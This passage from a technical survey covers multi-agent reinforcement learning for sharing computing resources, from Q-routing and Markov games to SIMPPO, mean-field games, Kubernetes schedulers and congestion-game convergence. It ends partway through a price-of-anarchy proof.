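# Reinforcement learning for allocating shared resources among software agents

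## Agents, shared resources and the learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards the actions that score well. Since the early 1990s researchers have applied it to sharing computing resources. A data centre has limited processor time and memory, a network link carries a limited number of bits a second, and a job that takes the next place in a queue delays the job behind it. When many programs draw on the same pool, each program's choice changes what the others get, which makes learning harder than it is for one program alone.

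### The resources and the agents

Hady, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resources Allocation Optimization*, define the basic allocation problem as follows. Task $i$ receives an amount $x_i$ of the resource, each amount has a floor and a ceiling, and the amounts may not add up to more than the total $N$. The aim is to maximise some function $f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. This could be total throughput or the share of the worst-off task, which can favour quite different allocations. The constraints also depend on the kind of resource. Bandwidth and memory can be divided into fractions, but a physical machine must be allocated whole. Processor time renews every second, so its limit applies at each moment, whereas storage stays occupied, so its limit applies to the running total.

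An agent is a program that observes part of a system and chooses actions, and designers have put agents in different places. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Job Scheduling and Resource Management in Cloud Computing*, describe a scheduler that assigns each arriving task to one of a platform's machines. Schaerf, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *Adaptive Load Balancing*, imagined an office where many personal computers send jobs to a few shared workstations. Each sender is an agent, and the workstations make no decisions. Tumer and Lawson (2003), in *Collectives for Multiple Resource Job Scheduling Across Heterogeneous Servers*, attached agents to the servers, where they set the probabilities that a waiting job runs locally or goes to a neighbouring server.

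### Ten jobs and two servers

A toy case shows most of the difficulty. Ten agents each have one job to send. Server A takes 10 units of time over every job, however many jobs arrive. Server B takes as many units over each job as there are jobs on B, so a lone job finishes in 1 unit and ten jobs take 10 units each. With $k$ jobs on B, the total delay is

$$D(k) = 10\,(10-k) + k^2,$$

where the first term is the delay on A and the second is the delay on B.

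| Jobs on B | Delay of each job on B | Total delay | Delay for one job that moves from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 91 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 75 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 84 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 91 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | – |

Suppose the operator's goal for the whole system (the system goal) is a low total delay. The best split puts five jobs on B, for a total of 75 units. The fifth job on B adds 9 units to the total, its own 5 plus one more for each of the four jobs already there, which is less than the 10 it would add on A. A sixth job on B would add 11.

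An agent that considers only its own delay moves from A to B whenever the move shortens that delay. With five jobs on B, moving cuts its delay from 10 units to 6. Agents keep gaining from such moves until nine jobs are on B, when the last agent on A faces 10 units on either server. Self-interested choice therefore puts nine or ten jobs on B, for a total delay of 91 or 100 units. The total of 100 is the same as if all ten jobs ran on A. Game theorists call the ratio between the worst stable outcome and the best possible one, here 100/75, the price of anarchy.

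The best split also has a drawback, because five agents wait 10 units so that the other five can wait 5. For this sort of reason, Schaerf and colleagues aimed for a small spread of delays across jobs as well as a low average.

### Why fixed rules are hard to tune

In the toy case a programmer could write "five jobs to B" into the software, because nothing ever changes. Schaerf and colleagues simulated a larger version in which conditions do change, with 100 agents and five servers whose capacities were 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10. They first looked for the best fixed split at each of three loads. The best split varied so much with load that one suited to a quiet night would be badly wrong at the daytime peak. When each agent submitted about 3.6 jobs an hour, the best split put all 100 agents on the fastest server. At 10.8 jobs an hour it was 66, 16, 16, 1 and 1, and at 36 jobs an hour it was 40,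 20, 20, 10 and 10, in proportion to capacity.

They then let the load jump at random between the three levels. The best single fixed split averaged 69.2 seconds per 1,000 units of work, and agents that learned from their own past delays did better if the researchers chose the learning settings well. When the capacities also moved among the servers, the best fixed split's average rose to 118.6 seconds, while the learners stayed below about 95 seconds. Under a constant load the fixed splits did slightly better, as expected, since the researchers had picked them with full knowledge of the load and the capacities.

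In the same experiments, Schaerf and colleagues also tested a simple rule by which an agent queries every server about its load and picks the least busy. Under the random load, this rule averaged 48.1 seconds, much faster than the learners. In that study, learning offered a way to cope when agents cannot query the servers and know only how long their own earlier jobs took.

The more general criticisms of fixed rules come from researchers arguing for learning, so they warrant a little caution. Hady and colleagues point out that linear programming, the standard tool for problems with linear costs and limits, requires one party to know every resource and constraint, and takes a lot of computation to run in real time on a large system. Gu and colleagues object that scheduling heuristics rely on prior knowledge and static models, and adapt poorly when arrivals and demands fluctuate quickly. *An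 Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) had already described hand-tuned distributed systems as laborious to build and often fragile. These criticisms are plausible, but the shifting splits in the five-server simulation are more specific evidence.

### The learning loop

At each time step $t$, an agent observes all or part of the system's state $s_t$. It then chooses an action $a_t$ using its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions. The system moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$. For a job scheduler, Gu and colleagues include in the state each task's requirements and progress, and each machine's availability and cost. The action assigns a task to a machine. The reward is often a weighted combination of aims such as response time and energy use.

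Rewards have to count over time, because a choice that pays now may cost later. A long job that starts on an idle machine still occupies it when an urgent job arrives. The agent therefore learns to maximise its expected discounted return,

$$G_t = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,j}\, r_{t+j}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The discounted return is the sum of all future rewards, with each reward counting for less the later it comes. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

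Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action. The entry is an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, which brings a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, the agent corrects the entry:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\Big(r + \gamma \max_{b}\, Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\Big).$$

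Here $b$ ranges over the actions available in $s'$. Each update moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Amato (2024) notes in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, for a single agent that sees the whole state, the estimates converge on the right values as long as the agent keeps exploring and $\alpha$ shrinks over time. Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, represent the policy itself as an adjustable function and nudge it in the direction that raises the return.

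### When the other agents learn too

Suppose an agent in the two-server case has learned that jobs on B take 3 units. The other nine agents learn the same thing and start using B, and soon jobs there take 9 units. The server hasn't changed, but the agent's estimate is now wrong because the other agents changed their behaviour. Researchers call this difficulty non-stationarity. Littman's 1994 paper *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* traced it to the Markov decision process, the mathematical model behind single-agent learning. That model assumes the environment's rules stay fixed, so it doesn't allow for a second agent that adapts.

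Littman proposed a wider model, the Markov game. It has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A_i$ for each of $n$ agents. A transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and every agent has a reward function $R_i$ of its own:

$$T: S \times A_1 \times \dots \times A_n \to \mathrm{PD}(S), \qquad R_i: S \times A_1 \times \dots \times A_n \to \mathbb{R},$$

where $\mathrm{PD}(S)$ stands for the probability distributions over states. Each agent $i$ maximises its own expected discounted return, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{j} \gamma^{\,j} r_{i,t+j}\big]$. In words: all the agents act at once, and their joint action settles both what happens next and what each of them earns. The two-server case is a Markov game with only one state. The joint action is the list of ten choices, and $R_i$ is minus the delay of agent $i$'s job.

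Littman's own experiments covered only a two-player game, a simple form of soccer on a 4-by-5 grid, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. One Q-learning policy, trained against another Q-learner, won 99.5% of its games against a random opponent. Littman then froze that policy and trained a new learner against it, and the frozen policy lost every game to the new learner. Unlike the soccer players, the ten agents sharing servers can all gain or lose together, but the result is an early warning that a policy's score depends on the other agents' policies.

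Real agents also see only part of the system. Amato sets out the standard model for this situation, in which each agent's policy maps the history of its own observations to an action. A policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history, but using the whole history greatly increases the number of possible policies. Suppose the ten agents play the two-server game for five rounds, and after each round an agent learns only whether its job was fast or slow. Amato's counting formula gives 31 possible histories, and therefore $2^{31}$ (about two billion) deterministic policies for a single agent and about $2 \times 10^{93}$ combinations for all ten. That is too many to search exhaustively, so practical methods look for policies that do well without proving that they are the best.

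### Who sets the rewards

The definition of a Markov game does not specify where the reward functions come from. Authors use "cooperative" for three arrangements that differ in this respect, and a result for one may not hold for the others.

In Amato's strict sense, all agents receive the same reward. If every agent in the two-server case receives the reward $-D(k)$, the best split becomes stable. With five jobs on B, a move in either direction raises the total from 75 to 76, so no agent gains by moving alone. However, a team reward gives an agent little information about its own contribution to the result. In a simulated network of servers, Tumer and Lawson found that agents with a team reward only marginally outperformed conventional load balancing. They explain that noise from the other agents' actions hides the effect of any one agent's action, and that the problem grows with the number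 of agents.

A single designer may instead write a separate reward for each agent. Wolpert and Tumer's central problem was to find individual rewards such that agents who pursue them also raise a score for the whole system. The designer owns every agent and can choose the rewards freely. In the two-server case, charging each agent for its own delay and for the delay it adds to other jobs would keep five jobs on B. Difference rewards build on that idea, and rewards of this family did up to four times better than load balancing in Tumer and Lawson's simulations. If the designer carelessly rewards each agent only for keeping its own delay short, that delay becomes a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the system goal. This leads to a small case of proxy failure, because past the fifth job on B, every agent that shortens its own delay increases the total delay.

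The remaining arrangement is a platform with self-interested tenants, such as companies that rent capacity from the same cloud provider. Each tenant's agent serves that tenant, and the operator cannot rewrite its reward. The operator can change prices, quotas or queueing rules and see how the tenants respond. Wolpert and Tumer compare this position to a regulator's, who must add incentives to the motives people already have. They add that a designer who writes the rewards does not need auctions or similar mechanisms to get honest answers. An operator with tenants may well need them, because a tenant can gain by overstating its needs.

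Schaerf and colleagues found a related temptation in their five-server simulation. They let 10 of the 100 agents always use the server with the best record, while the other 90 occasionally tried alternatives. The 10 averaged 59.7 seconds per 1,000 units of work and the 90 averaged 65.2, because the minority benefited from the others' exploration without the delays of exploring. If every agent does the same, all of them do worse. Schaerf and colleagues call the exploring agents "cooperative", but each of those agents learned only from its own delays, so the word describes their behavior and does not imply a common reward. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (2023) makes the distinction clearer by treating pure and mixed motivation separately.

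### From packet routing to deep reinforcement learning

The earliest work concerned network traffic. In *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks* (1993), Boyan and Littman put a learner in every node of a simulated network and called the method Q-routing. Each node $x$ keeps an estimate $Q_x(d,y)$ of how long a packet will take to reach destination $d$ by way of neighbour $y$. When $x$ sends a packet to $y$, $y$ returns its best estimate $t$ of the time remaining. Node $x$ then moves its estimate towards $q+s+t$, where $q$ is the time the packet spent in $x$'s queue and $s$ is the time it spent on the link. On an irregular network of 36 nodes, Q-routing did nearly as well as shortest-path routing under light traffic, and it kept delivering packets at loads where shortest-path routing congested two central nodes. When traffic fell again, Q-routing did not fully return to the shortest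 paths, because a node updates its estimate only for the neighbour it uses. *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (2025) lists this lack of exploration among the method's main weaknesses.

In 1995, Schaerf and colleagues studied how agents choose servers rather than routes, and in 2003 Tumer and Lawson extended the work to jobs that need several resources at once. According to *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), researchers tried policy-gradient methods for routing in 2001 and 2002, and one of these methods did substantially better than Q-routing when the best policy was to choose among routes at random.

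Boyan and Littman also tried a neural network in place of the table, with inconclusive results. Deep Q-networks, introduced in 2015, made that substitution workable. Amato explains that they keep learning steady by training the network on stored past experience and measuring its errors against a separate copy of the network. A table needs an entry for every possible state, which rules it out for a data centre where hundreds of machines each have their own load and queue, but a neural network can produce an estimate for a state it has never encountered. Deep reinforcement learning has since become a common choice in research on cloud scheduling. Gu and colleagues sort this research into value-based, policy-based, multi-agent and more advanced methods.

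## How learned allocators are built

A designer who replaces the table with a neural network still has to choose how many policies to train and what information each one receives. Four designs cover most of the possibilities, and they differ in what an agent observes and controls and in how quickly the amount of training needed grows with the number of agents.

### Four designs

The most direct design is one scheduler that receives every agent's observations and outputs an action for each of them. No other learner shares the system, so non-stationarity disappears. The trouble is the number of combinations. If agent $i$ has $|A_i|$ possible actions, then $N$ agents have

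$$|A| = \prod_{i=1}^{N} |A_i|$$

joint actions, as Qiu, Mao and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning for Resource Management in Multi-tenant Serverless Platforms* (2022), point out. Each new agent multiplies the total instead of adding to it. In the two-server case, ten agents with two choices each have 1,024 joint actions. Now suppose that each agent manages one cloud program and has seven options: raise or lower the program's processor share, its memory or its number of copies, or change nothing. Five such agents have 16,807 joint actions, twelve have about 13.8 billion, and 110 have about $9 \times 10^{92}$.

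Qiu, Mao and colleagues ruled out a central learner without testing one, because a single server may host tens or even hundreds of programs. Their argument applies to a learner that has to search through the agents' joint actions. A designer can avoid that search by splitting the decision into smaller steps, though this usually risks missing some good combinations. Even with smaller steps, the scheduler's input combines the observations of all the agents, so the designer has to rebuild and retrain the network whenever a program arrives or leaves.

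At the opposite extreme, each agent learns independently from its own observations and reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Schaerf and colleagues simulated 100 job senders that learned this way. Adding an agent requires only one more learner, which makes the design attractive for large systems. But it does nothing to reduce non-stationarity, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn.

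Central training with local execution lies between these extremes. Many policy-gradient methods train two networks: an actor, which is the policy itself, and a critic, which estimates the return from each state. Training uses this estimate to judge whether an action did better than expected. Only the actor runs after training, so the critic can use information that no agent will have in deployment, such as the state of the whole system. Hady and colleagues list methods of this kind, along with others that split a team-wide value into each agent's contribution. Because each actor chooses for only one agent, its options no longer multiply as agents are added. However, the critic's input still grows with the number of agents, and training requires collecting every agent's data in one place.

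Mean-field methods, which use an idea from physics, replace the other agents with a summary of their behaviour. In the two-server case, the nine agents other than the one deciding can make their choices in 512 ways, but the delay on server B depends only on how many of them chose B, which has ten possible values. The summary loses nothing here because the jobs are interchangeable. When one program needs memory and another needs processor time, an average hides that difference, which affects how resources should be allocated.

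| Design | What an agent observes when it acts | What it controls | What grows with the number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central scheduler | The whole system | Every allocation | The joint actions multiply and the input lengthens |
| Independent learners | Its own part of the system | Its own allocation | One more learner for each agent |
| Central training, local execution | Its own part of the system | Its own allocation | One more actor for each agent, and a longer critic input |
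| Mean-field methods | Its own part, sometimes with a summary of the others | Its own allocation | At most one more learner for each agent; the summary keeps its size |

### One agent for each function

*SIMPPO* (Qiu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) compared some of these designs on working machines for serverless computing, in which customers upload small programs called functions and the cloud provider decides how much processor time and memory each one gets. Every copy of a function runs in a container, an isolated package with its own resource limits. The researchers assigned one agent to each function on OpenWhisk, an open-source platform in which a controller passes incoming requests to worker machines.

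The provider wants each function to meet its service-level objective (SLO), a stated performance target such as 99% of requests answered within 100 milliseconds, without leaving hardware idle. An agent's state reflects both aims. It contains the function's processor and memory utilisation, its current resource limits, its number of containers, the latest change in its request rate, and what Qiu and colleagues call the SLO preservation ratio, $SP$. This ratio is 1 when the function meets its target. Otherwise it is the target latency divided by the measured latency, so a function with a target of 100 milliseconds that takes 200 has a ratio of 0.5.

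The agent can act in two ways: it changes the processor share or memory limit of its containers, or it changes how many containers there are. After each step it receives the reward

$$r_t = \alpha\, SP(t) + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\big(RU_{\text{cpu}}(t) + RU_{\text{mem}}(t)\big) + \text{penalty},$$

where $RU$ is the fraction of each allocated resource that the function uses. The penalty is $-1$ if the agent tries something impossible, such as scaling beyond its limits, or if it reverses its previous decision straight away. Otherwise it is zero.

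The weight $\alpha$ was 0.3, so meeting the target earns 0.3 and full utilisation earns 0.7. A function that takes twice its target latency while using all its processor time and memory scores 0.85, while one that meets its target at 80% processor and 60% memory utilisation scores 0.79. But the agents do not seem to have produced slow, busy functions. When each agent ran alone, function latency was similar to that under ENSURE, a hand-tuned scaling rule for the same platform, and processor utilisation was about 24% higher.

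Each agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. PPO compares the new probability of an action with the old one,

$$p_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(p_t(\theta)\,A_t,\ \text{clip}(p_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big].$$

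Here $A_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Qiu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so making a good action more than 20% more likely in one update doesn't increase the objective any further. Other researchers had suggested that such small steps might also reduce non-stationarity, because each agent would then see the others' policies change slowly.

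The main experiments ran on five physical machines, one for the controller and four for the functions, each with 28 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. Twelve standard benchmark functions covered tasks such as resizing images, generating web pages and ranking the nodes of a graph. The researchers based each function's latency target on its 99th-percentile latency, also called tail latency or p99, which is the response time that 99% of requests do not exceed. They set the target 15% above the function's p99 when it ran alone.

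Some of the request rates used in training came from two weeks of records from Microsoft's Azure Functions service in 2019, and the rest from synthetic patterns with flat or fluctuating load. Qiu and colleagues drew a rate at random from the Azure records at every step, rather than replaying them in order, so that the agents would meet as many loads as possible. But random sampling removes the daily rhythms and gradual build-ups of real traffic, which a deployed allocator could learn to use.

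### What happened when the agents shared a cluster

An agent training alone settled on a stable policy after about 300 episodes. After training each of the twelve agents in isolation, Qiu and colleagues ran all twelve functions at the same time. The functions' p99 latencies rose to between 2.2 times (file compression) and 4.8 times (graph search) their isolated levels.

In the experiments, the agents upset each other's decisions. In one episode, agent 1 raised its function's processor shares by 256 while agent 2 raised its own by 512. A container's portion of a busy processor depends on its shares relative to those of the other containers. If both containers had started with 512 shares, agent 1's increase alone would have raised its portion from 50% to 60%, but the two increases together would have reduced it to 43%. Qiu and colleagues report that the resulting policy raised p99 latency by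 up to 14 times compared with the isolated case.

In the other episode, agent 1 added a container that needed 256 MB of memory, but its server had only 128 MB free, so the platform placed the container on another server. The function's requests had to wait because this meant starting a new virtual machine. In the same step, agent 2 removed a 128 MB container from the original server. If agent 2 had acted first, the new container would have fit there. Qiu and colleagues compare each agent's step to a database transaction without a lock, because other agents may change the state between the agent's reading it and acting on it.

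In these results, each agent faced conditions that its training had not included, which researchers call distribution shift. The agents had stopped learning, so they were not adapting to one another's updates. Crowding on the hardware does not seem to explain the slowdown either. In a later test on the same platform, 27 functions ran with agents that had trained together, and their latency stayed close to the isolated level.

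Non-stationarity in the strict sense appeared when the researchers trained twelve ordinary single-agent learners side by side from the start. The agent that managed a prime-number function earned 55.9% less reward per episode than it had alone, and its reward varied more. None of the twelve agents settled within the same training budget. PPO's small policy updates were evidently not enough to fix the problem in that time, though a longer run might have ended differently.

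With several tenants on the platform, p99 latency under ENSURE, a hand-tuned rule, was about 27% to 33% above the isolated baseline, compared with an increase of 120% to 380% for agents trained separately. Functions therefore ran faster under ENSURE, although it tends to reserve more hardware than it needs.

### The virtual agent

SIMPPO is the researchers' remedy. From each agent's point of view, it merges the environment and all the other agents into one "virtual agent", which turns a problem with many players into a problem with two. The virtual agent is a short list of numbers. For agent $i$, the list includes the total resource limits of all the other agents, the total of their latest scaling actions, and averages such as

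$$MSP^i(t) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} SP^j(t),$$

which is the others' mean SLO preservation ratio. It also includes their mean utilisation and the spread of these quantities across agents. The list has the same length for 5 agents as for 100, and their order doesn't matter, so a designer can add a function without rebuilding any network.

A coordinator program computes the list and sends it to each agent, whose critic uses it alongside the agent's own state. The policy network has the same form as in the single-agent version. SIMPPO combines elements of two of the four designs by training with system-wide information and compressing that information into mean-field averages. Each agent also receives a team reward, which is the average of all the agents' individual rewards. A provider can do this because it runs every agent itself. Qiu and colleagues say the method would not suit services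 where customers manage their own resources and cannot see into one another's systems.

The researchers sorted functions into those that depend mainly on the processor, memory, or input and output, and kept one trained model for each type. The agent for a new function starts with a copy of the matching model's parameters. When functions joined or left, this parameter sharing made the drop in reward 20% to 54.8% smaller and cut retraining from around 600 episodes to about half that.

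Twelve SIMPPO agents training together converged after about 500 episodes, or roughly two hours. With 27 functions on the platform, p99 latency was about 1.5% to 9.2% higher than single agents had achieved in isolation. The increase was smallest for I/O-bound functions and largest for memory-heavy ones, including a function that converts text to HTML, where latency rose from 178.8 to 196.8 milliseconds.

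It is less clear which part of SIMPPO produced the improvement. Compared with the learners that failed to settle, its agents received the virtual agent's averages, a team reward instead of individual ones, and smaller training batches. Qiu and colleagues tested parameter sharing separately, but they did not test either the averages or the team reward without the other, so either could account for much of the gain.

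The researchers tested their choice of averages against a variant that averaged every variable in the agents' states, as mean-field theory suggests. The variant's performance loss relative to the isolated baseline was 2.6 to 9.7 times as large. They explain that redundant inputs make it harder for a small network to find the useful ones. This is plausible, but it also means the good results relied on people who knew which measurements to pick, the sort of hand-tuning that learning was supposed to reduce.

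SIMPPO grew out of MA-PPO, a system Qiu and colleagues had presented earlier in 2022. MA-PPO used similar averages and a team reward on the same kind of five-machine cluster, but it had no parameter sharing and started with five functions. With separately trained agents, tail latency was up to 4.6 times its level in isolation, and MA-PPO brought the increase below 10%. The two papers should not count as independent measurements. Both report a 55.9% drop in reward, one for five agents and the other for twelve. Both also give latencies of 1,190.2 and 1,211.5 milliseconds for the sentiment-analysis function, although one test had 15 functions on the platform and the other had 27.

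To test whether SIMPPO could handle more agents, the researchers moved it to 22 virtual machines on IBM's cloud, 20 of which ran functions. They increased the number of functions from 20 to as many as 130. Tail latency with 110 agents differed by less than 1.9% from tail latency with 20. The available memory and processor cores grew in proportion to the number of functions, so this is good evidence that the method handles many agents, but little evidence of how it would perform in a cluster that becomes more crowded.

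Adding new functions also disrupted a large group less than a small one. The reward fell by 17.9% when two functions joined a group of five, but by only 5.9% when two joined a group of 110. This fits the theory behind mean-field methods, in which each agent affects the average less as the number of agents grows. Each agent took about 240 milliseconds to reach a decision and used only 0.3% of a processor. The decision time did not delay customers' requests, because the agents adjust resources separately from the path that requests follow.

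### Self-interested users and the mean-field game

A team reward assumes that all the agents work for the same operator. In the same year, much the same research group instead treated each cloud user as self-interested and gave every agent its own reward, in *A Mean-Field Game Approach to Cloud Resource Management with Function Approximation* (Mao, Qiu and colleagues).

Their model begins with infinitely many identical agents, so that no single agent has any effect on the whole. The population distribution $\mu$ describes what fraction of the agents are in each state. One representative agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s, a, \mu)$, which depends on the crowd but not on any particular member of it. The aim is to find a policy $\pi^*$ and a distribution $\mu^*$ that satisfy

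$$\pi^* = \Gamma_1(\mu^*), \qquad \mu^* = \Gamma_2(\pi^*, \mu^*).$$

The function $\Gamma_1$ returns the best policy for an agent that faces a given crowd, and $\Gamma_2$ returns the crowd that results one step later if everyone follows a given policy. When both equations hold, the crowd stays as it is and no agent can gain by being the only one to change its policy. This is a Nash equilibrium for a very large population. Mao and colleagues add a small bonus for random choices, which keeps the agents exploring and shifts the equilibrium slightly. Such an equilibrium can still be wasteful, as in the two-server case.

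An obvious way to find the equilibrium is to hold the crowd still, compute the best policy against it, let the crowd move, and repeat. Mao and colleagues argue that this is slow and makes the learned policies swing back and forth, because each new crowd undoes what the agent has just learned. Their algorithm changes both a little at a time. In each round it estimates how good the current policy is, works out a direction of improvement, moves the policy a short way in that direction, and moves the crowd by

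$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\beta_t)\,\mu_t + \beta_t\,\Gamma_2(\pi_t, \mu_t).$$

The step size $\beta_t$ is much smaller than the policy's step size. For a run of 100,000 rounds, the theory gives about 0.0001 for $\beta_t$ and 0.01 for the policy, ignoring constant factors. The policy therefore adapts faster than the crowd shifts, which keeps non-stationarity bounded.

Mao and colleagues tested this method in simulation on two standard problems, one modeling an epidemic and the other modeling agents that track a common target. They measured exploitability, the amount that one agent could gain by departing from the learned policy while everyone else followed it. Exploitability fell to zero in both problems. The version that held the crowd fixed reached a similar point, but with large swings on the way. They also proved that the method converges when a linear function represents the policy, though the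 proof does not extend to neural networks.

The rest of the evidence comes from OpenWhisk on 22 virtual machines, with 50 functions and request patterns from the Azure records. These experiments used a finite number of agents, with the average of their states in place of $\mu$, and allowed for several types of agent because real functions differ. With neural networks, the system used 29% fewer containers than ENSURE, and its p99 latency was 14.8% to 29.6% lower. Its latency was also 33.6% to 67.3% lower than with OpenWhisk's own resource manager. The linear version, which has the convergence proof, also beat ENSURE on latency, by up to 25.5%, but it got less reward than the neural networks and took about 300 more episodes to converge.

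Mao and colleagues did not test SIMPPO or independent learners, but their method can be roughly compared with SIMPPO by using ENSURE as a shared baseline. For a function that uploads files, SIMPPO's latency was about 23% lower than ENSURE's, according to SIMPPO's reported figures. That reduction is within the range for the mean-field game. The numbers of functions and machines differed, so this doesn't show that the methods are equally good, but there is no sign that separate rewards worsen performance much on this platform.

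The experiment also tests a mild kind of self-interest. The researchers gave every function's agent the same reward formula, a weighted sum of service quality and utilisation, much as in SIMPPO. No customer could choose a different aim or overstate a need. The results therefore apply more to a provider that gives each function's agent a separate reward than to a platform whose customers bring their own agents.

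### Local schedulers on Kubernetes

More recent work has applied central training with local execution to Kubernetes, the widely used open-source system for running containers across many machines. *KMPS* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) considers small "edge" clusters close to users, with a larger, more distant cloud data centre as a reserve. An agent at each edge cluster's access point decides where to send the requests that arrive there.

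The test system had three edge clusters of six worker machines each and a cloud cluster with another six, all virtual machines with four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. An agent had 19 options for where to send a request, the 18 edge machines and the cloud. It observed the request, the local queues, the free processor time and memory, and the network delay to the cloud. Before each decision, a filter removed any machine without enough free resources. A shared critic received the state of the whole system during training, while the agents used local information to make decisions every quarter of a second.

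KMPS also has a central policy, which runs in the cloud and adjusts how many copies of each of 12 services run on the edge machines. It acts every 25 seconds, a slower pace that gives it time to collect information from every cluster. For each machine, it can add or remove a copy of one service or do nothing, which makes 25 options. Choosing for all 18 machines at once would mean about $10^{25}$ combinations, so the policy first selects a few machines that need attention and then picks a change for each.

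Huang and colleagues compared local scheduling, where access points decide for themselves, with centralised scheduling, where one scheduler decides for all of them. At 100 to 200 requests a second, local scheduling took 40 to 50 milliseconds and centralised scheduling took 350 to 400. At 500 to 600 requests a second, local scheduling took about 130 milliseconds and centralised scheduling nearly 1,000. The researchers attribute the gap to the work of gathering and coordinating information across the system. Their other measurements support this, since the neural networks took about the same time to produce a decision in every method they timed.

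The size of the gap deserves some caution. At the same high load, Huang and colleagues report an average end-to-end delay of 24.5 to 30.8 milliseconds for their method. That is less than the 130 milliseconds for scheduling alone, so the two figures must measure different things. The test conditions were also partly artificial. The machines and the Kubernetes software were real, but a generator produced the requests from records of Alibaba's workloads, and software added the network delays between clusters.

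KMPS beat two single-agent learning methods on delay and energy use under heavy load, but only KMPS could send work to neighbouring clusters. Some of its advantage may therefore come from having more machines to choose from rather than from how it was trained. The share of requests that finished on time rose by a little over 5% compared with the baselines, a smaller overall gain than the scheduling times suggest.

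## When independent learners reach a stable allocation

In the OpenWhisk experiments, twelve agents that trained together with individual rewards never settled, while twelve SIMPPO agents did. There is no general theoretical rule for predicting which will happen. Etesami (2026) notes in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* that finding even an approximate equilibrium of an arbitrary Markov game is computationally intractable. In some fairly simple games, policy-gradient learners can fail to converge even if they start close to an equilibrium. Convergence guarantees therefore require games with additional structure. Shared servers provide some of this structure, because the delay on a server often depends on how many jobs it has, not on whose jobs they are.

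### Why one-at-a-time improvement stops

In a congestion game, each agent picks one or more resources, and the cost of resource $e$ is a function $c_e(m)$ of the number of agents $m$ that use it. The two-server case is a congestion game with $c_A(m) = 10$ and $c_B(m) = m$. Every congestion game has a potential function, a single number that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own cost when that agent alone changes its choice. If $n_e$ agents use resource $e$, the potential is

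$$\Phi = \sum_{e}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n_e} c_e(j).$$

One can read the formula as if the agents joined each resource one at a time. Each agent adds to $\Phi$ the delay it faces when it joins, but not the extra delay it causes for agents already there.

When one agent moves from A to B, the sum for A loses its last term, $c_A(n_A)$, which is the delay the agent had. The sum for B gains the term $c_B(n_B+1)$, which is the delay the agent now has. No other term changes, so the total changes by exactly as much as the agent's own delay. This holds for any agent, because the formula contains only counts. Etesami writes out the same proof for agents that use several resources at once.

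With $k$ jobs on B, the two-server potential is

$$\Phi(k) = \frac{k(k+1)}{2} + 10\,(10-k).$$

| Jobs on B | Potential | Total delay | Gain for the next agent that moves to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 9 |
| 5 | 65 | 75 | 4 |
| 8 | 56 | 84 | 1 |
| 9 | 55 | 91 | 0 |
| 10 | 55 | 100 | – |

If all ten agents start on A, the first to move gains 9 units, the next gains 8, and so on down to 1 for the ninth. These gains total 45, so the potential falls from 100 to its minimum of 55. In any congestion game, every improving move lowers $\Phi$, so the agents can never return to an earlier arrangement. Since the number of arrangements is finite, they must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium.

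The agents' moves reduce the potential, when the goal is to reduce the total delay. At the best split, the total delay is 75 and the potential is 65. The potential can still fall from there, so the agents keep moving until it reaches 55, which raises the total delay to at least 91. The two measures differ because an agent that joins $k$ others on B adds $k+1$ units to the potential but $2k+1$ units to the total delay on B.

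The argument also requires agents to move one at a time. Suppose each server's delay equalled its number of jobs and all ten agents were on the same server. An agent that moved alone would cut its delay from 10 units to 1, but if all ten moved together, they would face a delay of 10 units on the other server. Learners that change their policies gradually can often avoid such swings, though large demand can destabilise them too.

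### How wasteful a stable allocation can be

The price of anarchy, the ratio of the worst equilibrium's cost to the lowest possible cost, is 4/3 in the two-server case. This is the highest value possible when costs are linear in load and the load can be split into very small parts, as network traffic can.

The proof is short. Let $c_e(x) = a_e x + b_e$, with neither constant negative. Let $x_e$ be the load on resource $e$ at equilibrium, and $y_e$ the load in the best allocation. At equilibrium all traffic already uses its cheapest option, so rerouting it to the best allocation would not save anything if delays stayed as they are:

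$$\sum_e x_e\, c_e(x_e)\ \le\ \sum_e y_e\, c_e(x_e)\ =\ \sum_e y_e\, c_e(y_e) + \sum_e a_e\, y_e\,(x_e - y_e).$$

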